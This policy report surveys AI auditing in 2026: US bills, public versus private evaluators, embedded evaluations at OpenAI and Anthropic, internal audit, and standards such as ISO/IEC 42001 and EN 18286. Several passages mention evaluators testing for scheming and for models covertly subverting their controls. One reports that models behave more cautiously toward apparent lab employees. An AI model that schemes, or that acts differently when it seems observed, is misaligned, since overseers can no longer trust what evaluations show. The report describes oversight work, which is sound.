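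According to Transformer, the bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. Some members of the committee have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State. One reason to move it is that NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with finding fault in a leading industry's products. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But moving the centre would not by itself oblige anyone to follow its advice.

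The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have blocked many state AI laws for three years. The draft would also have moved the centre out of NIST and had it license private auditors, whose recommendations companies could ignore. After opposition to the limits on state law, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act separately in July. It required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

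The July version used much the same definition of catastrophic risk as the state laws, and it gave the government power to suspend a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, explains that this version would also have overridden new state laws on third-party audits. The revised version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

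Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Under its licensing system, a developer would need approval for each advanced model before release. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the regulator would not have to show that a model is dangerous to keep it off the market. Private verifiers would supply the evidence, so the regulator would still need staff who could recognise a superficial report. In September, Schiff had called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising ideas (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

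Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the tests would also cover unreleased research models. The centre could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources the company puts into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

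A limit on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce because the centre would need a measure of capability that keeps working as models improve, and many current tests don't. Computing power would be easier to measure, but a developer could stay within a limit on it and still make faster progress through better methods.

The draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. The Secretary might therefore have to decide whether to halt a model before the evaluators who should advise on that decision were in place.

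None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Government or private auditors

The small number of frontier developers is a good argument for government testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that relies on private assessors. It argues that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. A public tester also doesn't depend on fees from the company it tests, and it can use classified evidence.

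The same document warns that a rule against releasing untested models works only as well as the centre's capacity allows. Suppose five developers each release five models a year, and each model takes the 180 person-days of the illustrative six-week audit described in the section on staff. That comes to 4,500 person-days a year, or about 23 full-time people, roughly as many as CAISSI's present budget could pay for. If all five developers finished a model at the same time, the centre would need 30 people to test them in six weeks. With fewer, it would have to delay some releases or rush the tests, and companies losing money from a delay would press it to rush. Private firms would need as many specialists, but they could charge developers enough to hire them.

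Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, argues for private auditors in a press release on the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases. He says AI changes too fast for fixed rules and proposes a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could bring in people and new methods sooner than public recruitment. But if developers choose their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient. Catastrophes are also so rare that a careless verifier could go many years without having to answer for one.

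Private auditors also protect against political interference. On 9 June 2026, the day The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, and no minister or adviser could stop it. But METR could do the evaluation only because Anthropic cooperated, so a public debate that relied on private evaluators would depend on companies' willingness to cooperate. Having both government and private evaluators is safer, because a government and a developer will seldom want to hide the same finding.

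The most sensible way to divide testing between government and private auditors depends on the kind of evidence. Government testers are best placed to measure how much an AI system helps with weapons and serious cyberattacks, where the questions and answers may be secret, and only a government should have the power to block a release. Licensed private auditors can do the longer work of checking whether a company follows its own procedures, if the regulator can read their full reports and repeat some of their tests. A government would need a very large inspectorate to audit the thousands of hiring, lending and medical products itself, so it will mostly have to supervise private audits of them.

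This division would still fail if politicians could stop the public testers from publishing their findings. A law that made the American centre permanent could also give its director a fixed term and require the centre to publish a conclusion on every model it tests, with secret details removed. Britain's institute has no such legal protection either, and continues to publish because successive ministers have allowed it to.

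## Private evaluators, audit firms and internal audit teams

If governments kept only the secret tests and the power to block a release, private auditors would do most of the remaining work, but no existing group of them could do all of it. Specialist evaluators know how to test frontier models but have few staff, while accounting and certification firms have plenty of auditors, most of whom have never tested one.

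| Group | Approximate size | Typical product | Main income | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce | Small; teams of about six inside a developer | Model tests and reviews of companies' safety claims | Donations and grants, with fees in some cases | Too few people; access depends on the developer |
| Field-building bodies, such as AVERI and the AI Evaluator Forum | A handful of staff each | Research and shared rules for auditors | Donations and grants | They don't supply audits in quantity |
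| Accounting, consulting and certification firms | Up to hundreds of thousands of staff | Assurance reports and certificates | Fees from clients | Few agreed criteria for how an AI system should behave |
| Product-testing companies, such as UL Solutions | About 15,000 staff at UL Solutions | A mark on a product that has passed a published standard | Fees from manufacturers | AI products can change after the test |
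| EU notified bodies | About 50 for medical devices | Certificates that EU law requires | Fees from manufacturers | Slow designation for AI |

The sizes cover whole organisations, so they are a poor measure of capacity for AI audits. Most people at a large accounting firm work on tax, company accounts or consulting.

### Specialist evaluators

METR began by measuring what models can do on their own and now also reviews companies' risk reports. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer doesn't share. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, studies how models behave and investigates incidents.

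For the best-known private evaluators, staff are harder to find than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, seven times the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre, though donors may pay it over several years. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since otherwise nobody can audit that role. By that standard, no specialist evaluator could audit a whole frontier developer, but several could divide the company between them if somebody kept track of the parts none of them had examined.

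Small organisations that hold large companies' secrets are also attractive targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case, but developers will reasonably ask about such incidents before sharing more.

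### A typical engagement

Until recently, a developer usually gave an evaluator a nearly finished model shortly before release and reported the findings in its system card. Some evaluators also received earlier versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers of o3 early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and hacking. Outside testing continued with GPT-5.6. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* says its staff assessed the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage for the July 2026 system card, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

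Testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model. An evaluator who only has a login for two weeks can't find out whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with an employee's access.

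OpenAI agreed to a limited version of this in November 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the contract in unusual detail:

- **Time.** Transluce staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December.
- **Access.** They can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected alignment evaluations, many transcripts and documents from safety cases. OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
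- **Staff and money.** OpenAI must approve each person. It pays for computing and equipment but pays no fee.
- **Disputes.** Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- **Publication.** Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The board committee receives the full report.

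The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits. Suppose Transluce found that the tests work well on a released model but badly on a stronger internal one that OpenAI's staff use every day. The public would see only the good result. The committee would know both results, but with no outside pressure, any response would depend on its own willingness to act.

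Apollo's contract is larger. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months inside OpenAI examining only whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. At 200 working days a year, that is 400 person-days, more than twice the effort of the illustrative audit in the section on staff.

The contract also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in interviews with OpenAI employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from having a misunderstood remark published, but it also gives the company some control over testimony it dislikes. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

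Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers complained about the gap. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's promise. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to that promise and gives the company no veto over publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

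METR's study of four companies in early 2026 followed a third arrangement. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could go into the public report. This let METR compare competitors without showing any of them the others' secrets, but each company could withhold information about itself from the public.

Working inside a company also creates a technical problem. In August, Transluce researchers reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be employees of AI laboratories. An evaluator using a company's devices may look like such an employee, so it would be sensible to repeat important tests under several identities.

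### The evaluators named so far

OpenAI and Anthropic had both named outside evaluators well before the accord's deadline of 31 December 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the company's evaluators.

| Developer | Evaluator | Announced work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice |
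| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and debug training |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; another test of its monitoring, agreed in outline |
| OpenAI | Transluce | How well internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments |
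| Anthropic | Accenture | Model tests, red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Evaluation by specialists in biological risk |

Anthropic was also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

These organisations will do different kinds of work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training, so it is closer to a first-party consultant than to an independent auditor, even though it also plans to publish. The accord doesn't rule this out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that it never defines who may do an assessment or what independence requires. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions, and two companies could meet the same commitment with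 audits of very different quality.

Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, which is an average of at least $400 million a year between them. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, that could pay for more than 1,100 people, though the companies haven't said how much will go to staff. Accenture has a conflict of interest because it also has a large business helping clients use Claude, and was due to train about 30,000 staff on it under a deal that Anthropic (2025) announced. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

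### Bodies that build the field

AVERI helps to set standards for audits but doesn't offer them itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI tested a Gemini model in a secure enclave as a trial of the method. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Fortune reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years.

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare the terms of a six-week visit with those of a four-month one without piecing them together from blog posts.

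The developers may create their own testing body. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. A joint body could hire specialists for whom no single evaluator would have enough work, but it would also concentrate testing in an organisation that the developers had designed.

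### Accounting, certification and product-testing firms

Accounting firms know how to collect evidence, document it and defend an opinion that others will rely on. Shea Brown of BABL AI argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that the AI field should adopt these practices instead of inventing its own. His evidence comes from the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. The Big Four accounting firms that took part could check whether a platform had a risk process and followed its policies. The technical part of the audits went less well because hardly any criteria existed for how a recommendation algorithm should behave, so each firm had to develop its own.

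Brown also observes that firms with technical skill often lack training in assurance, and vice versa. One response is a joint service that combines the two, now offered by AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard. An accountant examines the client's controls in a SOC 2 report, a common form of assurance about data security, and the client's AI agents also go through technical tests. The service should suit a business that sells customer-service agents, but it isn't designed to find out whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities.

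Certification firms usually examine how a company manages its AI, but a well-managed company can still sell a biased hiring tool. Product-testing companies examine the system more directly. UL Solutions, an OSHA-recognised laboratory for testing electrical equipment, now also certifies products that contain AI. Its experience is most useful when AI controls something physical, such as a robot or a heating system, and the worst failures are familiar ones like fire and injury.

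Notified bodies are often divisions of the same testing and certification companies, such as TÜV SÜD and BSI. A member state designates each body for a particular law and range of products, so a body that can certify an implant may not be allowed to certify its AI under the AI Act. The European Commission lists designations in NANDO, a public database where manufacturers can check whether any body covers their product. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it gave delays in designating assessment bodies as one reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

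The number of bodies will matter less than their specialities. A company that makes AI for X-ray images needs a body with radiologists and machine-learning engineers, not one that specialises in lifts or toys.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has run one of the few organised trials of independent testing for ordinary AI products. The government-founded AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, the country's digital regulator, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair chose which risks to test for and designed its own tests for a real product, such as a chatbot that answers from company documents or a tool that summarises text. The organisers published the lessons in May.

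The pairs found that a product's use determined which risks were worth testing, and that general safety tests of the underlying model missed many of them. For example, a summary of a patient's record must include any drug allergy, and testing whether the model will discuss explosives does not check for that. Suitable test data hardly ever existed, so testers had to create realistic cases and awkward exceptions with help from people who knew the work, which took much of the effort. AI graders were almost unavoidable, but needed careful checking against human judgement.

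Testers in the pilot also learned to examine the steps inside a product as well as its final answers. Suppose a chatbot finds the right document 90% of the time, and the model then answers correctly in 95% of those cases. If it always fails without the right document, its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. A model that answered correctly in 99% of those cases would raise overall accuracy to 89.1%, while improving the search to 98% would raise it to 93.1%. Testing only the final answers would show that the chatbot made errors, but not that the owner should fix the search.

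All the participants volunteered, so the pilot can't show how testers would fare with a vendor who had something to hide. Its seventeen tests were also custom-made, so they don't provide a cheap method for testing thousands of products. In July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which also covers AI agents and risks such as data leaks and hidden instructions. If several hospitals test similar tools there, later hospitals may be able to reuse the first one's test cases.

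### The size of the market

Britain has the most useful official figures. The introduction's estimates of 524 companies, £1.01 billion and about 12,500 jobs come from the government's 2024 survey. The £1.01 billion is gross value added, roughly what the companies' work adds to the economy, not what clients spend on audits. It covers software tools, advice and training as well as independent examinations.

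Only 84 of the 524 companies (16%) specialised in AI assurance. Most of the rest sold it alongside other products or services. The 524 companies averaged 24 assurance jobs each. If the specialists matched that average, they employed about 2,000 people, including programmers and salespeople.

The illustrative country with 20,000 products also happened to need 2,000 auditors, but Britain's specialists could not take on that workload, since many of them build tools or advise clients on how to prepare for an audit. The survey also forecast that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035, but it could grow that much through sales of monitoring software without adding many people who can sign an audit report.

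### What an internal audit team adds

A developer's own auditors can monitor it all year, whereas outside auditors work there only for limited periods. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a chief audit executive draws up a plan based on the company's main risks, the board of directors approves it, and the audit team reports directly to the board. The team checks whether the people who build models and run the safety programme follow the company's rules, and whether those rules work, but does not do this work itself.

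This is still first-party work, but the direct line to the board makes it more than ordinary self-assessment, because a head of research can't quietly remove a finding they dislike. The EU's Code of Practice already asks signatories to assign responsibility for giving the board this kind of assurance. But in late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier companies covered the organisation as a whole rather than just particular technical claims.

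Internal auditors should in principle see everything they need. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, and an audit becomes weaker with each one the company withholds:

| Information | Examples | What auditors can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
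| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Technical | Logs, test results, model weights | Whether the system does what staff believe it does |

The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for incidents before its 2017 data breach, but had failed to patch known weaknesses in its software. Auditors who read only the documents could have given the company a good report.

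A company can staff its internal audit team with employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but needs time to learn how the company works. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can then stay with the executive. A company can also change its arrangement over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced team in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

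Internal audit teams will be hard to staff, because the people who best understand a developer's safeguards are usually those who built them. They would need a waiting period before auditing their own work, and a fast-growing company may not want to keep them off the subject they know best during that time.

Timing is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases. They suggest automated monitoring, yearly governance audits, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after a serious incident, but even a rapid review could take about half the time between releases.

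Outside auditors can save time by using the internal team's work. In financial audits, international standards allow this if the outside auditor first checks the team's objectivity, competence and methods, and then repeats some of its work. When auditing a frontier developer, the outside auditor could ask whether the chief audit executive can meet the board without managers present, whether the company has ever refused the team access, and what happened to the team's last ten unwelcome findings.

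The gap in Anthropic's biological filters shows where an internal audit team could help. Internal auditors with full access could check every route to the models each month, which a visiting team would struggle to do in six weeks. The visitors would still need to choose carefully which checks to repeat. If the internal team had missed a fault on one of 40 routes, visitors who rechecked five at random would have a 12.5% chance of finding it. They would do better to start with routes that are new, heavily used or run by a contractor, since a company's own list is most likely to be wrong about these.

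## Technical and management standards

Outside auditors can reuse an internal team's work only if both checked the company against the same requirements, which standards should supply. But most AI standards available in late 2026 cover how an organisation manages its systems, and few limit what a system may do.

### What two auditors need to agree on

Suppose two auditors examine the same tool for screening job applicants, which selects 40% of men and 34% of women. One divides the women's rate by the men's, gets 0.85 and passes the tool, because her firm accepts any ratio of at least 0.8. The other subtracts, gets a gap of 6 percentage points and fails it, because his firm allows no more than 5. Both calculated correctly, but an employer who reads only the verdicts can't tell why they differ.

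A standard prevents this if it supplies four things:

1. A defined object, such as version 3.2 of the tool with this employer's settings.
2. A requirement, such as selecting men and women at similar rates.
3. A test method, such as dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one for all applicants in the past year.
4. A pass mark, such as a ratio of at least 0.8.

The pass mark also has to allow for chance. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous, an auditor needs about 300 trials with no dangerous answers, as calculated in the section on testing.

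Accountants have a similar rule in ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial results, which requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. As Brown points out, an auditor can check whether selection rates stay within a stated tolerance, but not whether a system "is fair". Most criteria for AI are still developed for a single engagement rather than issued by a recognised body, so each auditor has to judge whether they are suitable.

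### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and effects on people. The organisation decides which apply and explains why in a "statement of applicability".

A certification audit of a company that sells hiring software would go roughly like this:

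1. The company defines the scope, which may be the whole business or a single product line.
2. In the first stage, the auditors read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the assessment of effects on applicants and the statement of applicability. They decide whether the company is ready for the full audit.
3. In the second stage, they interview staff and sample records. They might pick three products and check that staff assessed the risks of each, tested it before release and dealt with complaints. They also check that the company audits itself and that senior managers review the results.
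4. The auditors list any nonconformities, meaning requirements that the company doesn't meet. The company has to correct a major one before it gets a certificate, but a plan may be enough for a minor one.
5. Somebody at the certification firm who took no part in the audit makes the decision. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

The auditors in this process read test results but don't normally test the model. Suppose the company's records show that the tool scored women lower than men with identical applications. A director reviewed the results, as the company's procedure required, judged the difference acceptable and signed the form. The auditors could find that the company had followed its procedure, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

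The certificate does show that the company has put somebody in charge of its AI and has a way of handling complaints, which many small vendors lack. But the buyer should also ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, since the product on sale may be outside the scope. The model may also change during the certificate's three-year life. A frontier developer that releases a major model about every 110 days, the average Gomez and colleagues cite, would release about ten in that time.

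ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which already requires impartiality, competent auditors and enough time for each audit. An auditor who has only examined information security, for example, may not recognise that a company tested its model on its training data. According to Sensiba, an American audit firm, the accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, so the earliest accredited certifiers qualified before the final AI-specific rules were published.

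ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates from different firms more consistent, but the certificates can't reveal more about models as a result, because the standard the auditors apply sets no threshold that a model's behaviour must meet.

### European harmonised standards

In the EU, following a technical standard can have legal consequences. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards that turn the AI Act's general requirements into detailed ones. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether a published standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise.

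Providers may comply without using harmonised standards, but then they have to show entirely by themselves that they meet the requirements. Makers of biometric systems also need harmonised standards to avoid an outside examination. Some product laws similarly let manufacturers rely on standards instead of bringing in a notified body, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that they keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI.

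EN 18286, the first standard written to support the EU AI Act, covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. The Commission's decision citing the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 looks similar to ISO/IEC 42001, and a company certified against the older standard will already have much of the management structure it needs. In *EN 18286*, a presentation for the certification firm BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) explain that ISO/IEC 42001 applies to an organisation's management of AI in general, while EN 18286 applies to a defined set of AI systems and requires evidence on each. A provider of hiring software would need separate requirements, checks and technical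 documentation for each tool, and procedures for monitoring it after sale and reporting serious incidents. The provider can't drop these by declaring that a control doesn't apply.

The two standards also define quality differently. In ordinary quality management, it means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties, while in EN 18286 it means meeting legal requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, an employer might be satisfied with a tool that quickly rejects most applicants, but under EN 18286 the provider also has to consider the rejected applicants.

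EN 18286 is a management standard, so a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements on quality management, but not with those on the accuracy of its tool or the data used to train it. Those requirements need separate standards, most of which were unfinished in July. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, counts 18 publications from the responsible committee and 35 in development, including drafts on risk management, bias, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

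### How the delays moved the timetable

The Commission requested the standards on 22 May 2023, almost three years and five months before the first citation. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in late 2025 Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The work is also harder than most standardisation because it isn't purely technical. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes that CEN and CENELEC have to make discretionary choices about how much safety and protection of rights is appropriate. For example, engineers can measure how often a tool wrongly rejects people, but they can't determine an acceptable rate by measurement alone.

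In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a measure they called exceptional and temporary. It lets them publish a draft without the usual formal vote if the national members approve it at the enquiry stage, when everyone can comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments on such a draft would be addressed in the next version. A small group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

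Their concern is reasonable, because a company that follows a cited standard gets legal protection even if a commenter has already pointed out a fault in the standard. But waiting leaves providers without a standard, so they have to guess what the law requires, and two national authorities may guess differently.

EU legislators responded by postponing the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. In the Omnibus, they explain that late standards and late appointments of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. On the original date, 2 August 2026, the duties for hiring software would have started ten weeks before the first standard provided a presumption of conformity.

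The new dates apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026. EN 18286 took just under a year from enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in about spring 2027, and providers would have six or seven months to apply it before the December deadline. Any draft that reaches enquiry after the end of 2026 would probably be too late.

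The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act together with the older product laws. A maker of AI for X-ray images could then follow one set of requirements instead of reconciling two. But writing these standards adds work to a standards system already short of experts.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The NIST framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and much less specific. It groups its advice under four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and culture, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what to do with the results. NIST publishes separate guidance on running evaluations.

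Under "measure", for example, an organisation should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST doesn't specify which measure of fairness to use or what result would be unacceptable, and it deliberately lets each organisation set its own tolerance for risk. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a vendor "complies with" the framework, and NIST issues no certificate that would settle the matter.

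The framework becomes more useful for audits when a company turns it into specific commitments. NIST calls such an adaptation a profile. A vendor's profile might replace the general advice on bias with a promise to calculate selection ratios for every group each quarter and investigate any below 0.8. An auditor could check that, but the vendor has set its own standard, as frontier developers do in Illinois. The auditor should therefore report whether the standard is reasonable as well as whether the vendor met it.

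### AEF-1 and the terms of an evaluation

Unlike the other standards, AEF-1 concerns the arrangement between an outside evaluator and a developer. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A reader who doesn't know the terms can't tell whether an evaluator found no problem or wasn't allowed to look for one.

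Disclosing the terms keeps readers from taking Transluce's silence about OpenAI's internal-only models as good news. But disclosure doesn't improve the terms, and an evaluator with excellent terms can still run a poor test, so AEF-1 can't be used to determine whether a model passed.

### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, comes closer to supplying all four parts. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare for it, the standard has 51 requirements in six areas, including security, safety and reliability. These divide into 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Auditors review a company's operational controls every year, and the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months.

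The standard's greatest weakness is that it doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which to submit. A vendor could certify a simple agent that answers questions about opening hours and leave out one that issues refunds. Half of the controls are optional, so two certified agents may also have met rather different requirements.

The 2026 pairing with SOC 2 adds an accountant's opinion on whether the client's controls over data meet the criteria of the AICPA, the accountants' institute. For a customer-service agent, the accountant might check who can change the agent's instructions and whether the company records each change. This could reveal that a former employee can still change the instructions, which the technical tests wouldn't detect. Those tests could try to trick the agent into revealing another customer's order, a weakness the accountant's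 checks wouldn't find.

Quarterly retesting shortens the time that a fault can go unnoticed. If a fault appears at a random moment and the next test detects it, it goes unnoticed for about six and a half weeks on average, compared with 26 weeks under yearly testing. This improvement matters for a product whose prompts and underlying model may change every month. Many faults will still appear and disappear between tests, so the vendor also needs its own monitoring.

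KPMG expects AICPA's forthcoming revision of the SOC 2 criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI, which may bring some of these checks into the ordinary SOC 2 examination.

| Standard | Object | Requirement | Test method | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management system, within a scope the organisation chooses | Management procedures and the controls the organisation selects | Documents, interviews and samples of records | No uncorrected major nonconformity; none for the model |
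| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification firm | Competence, impartiality and enough audit time | Assessment by an accreditation body | The accreditation body's decision; none for the model |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for a defined set of AI systems | Procedures and evidence for each system | Review of the procedures and evidence | Conformity with the clauses; none for the model |
| NIST framework | Any AI system or organisation | Voluntary outcomes | The user's choice | None |
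| AEF-1 | The terms of an outside evaluation | Disclosure of the terms | None for the model | None for the model |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent that the vendor chooses | Mandatory and optional controls | Technical tests at least quarterly; yearly review | The mandatory controls |
| SOC 2 | A company's controls over data | AICPA's criteria | An accountant's examination | The accountant's opinion |

### Detailed rules or general principles

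The gaps in the last column are partly deliberate, because people who work on standards disagree about how specific they should be.

Detailed rules let buyers compare products. If every hiring tool has to reach a ratio of 0.8 by the same calculation, an employer can compare two vendors without reading two long reports, and a small vendor knows what to prepare for. Detailed rules also leave auditors less room to please clients. *Independent Evaluations*, from the American telecommunications agency NTIA, reports a commenter's argument that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. It is much easier to prove in court that an auditor miscalculated a ratio than that an auditor weighed ten factors badly.

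Critics reply that a detailed rule can be out of date within months. A test of dangerous abilities, for example, is out of date once the best models pass it. Critics also say that companies will design their products around the rule. Brundage and colleagues fear that frontier auditing could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind the industry. A company might then spend its safety budget on an outdated test because its certificate depends on it.

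Frequent revision can keep detailed rules current, and AIUC updates its standard every quarter. But it also makes scores harder to compare, and comparability is what made detailed rules attractive. If an agent scores 95% on the spring test and 80% on a harder autumn test, a buyer can't tell whether the agent has got worse. The standard's owner could solve this by running both tests on the same agents before switching, then publishing both sets of scores. That roughly doubles the testing for one quarter, which is affordable for a customer-service agent but expensive for long tests of frontier models.

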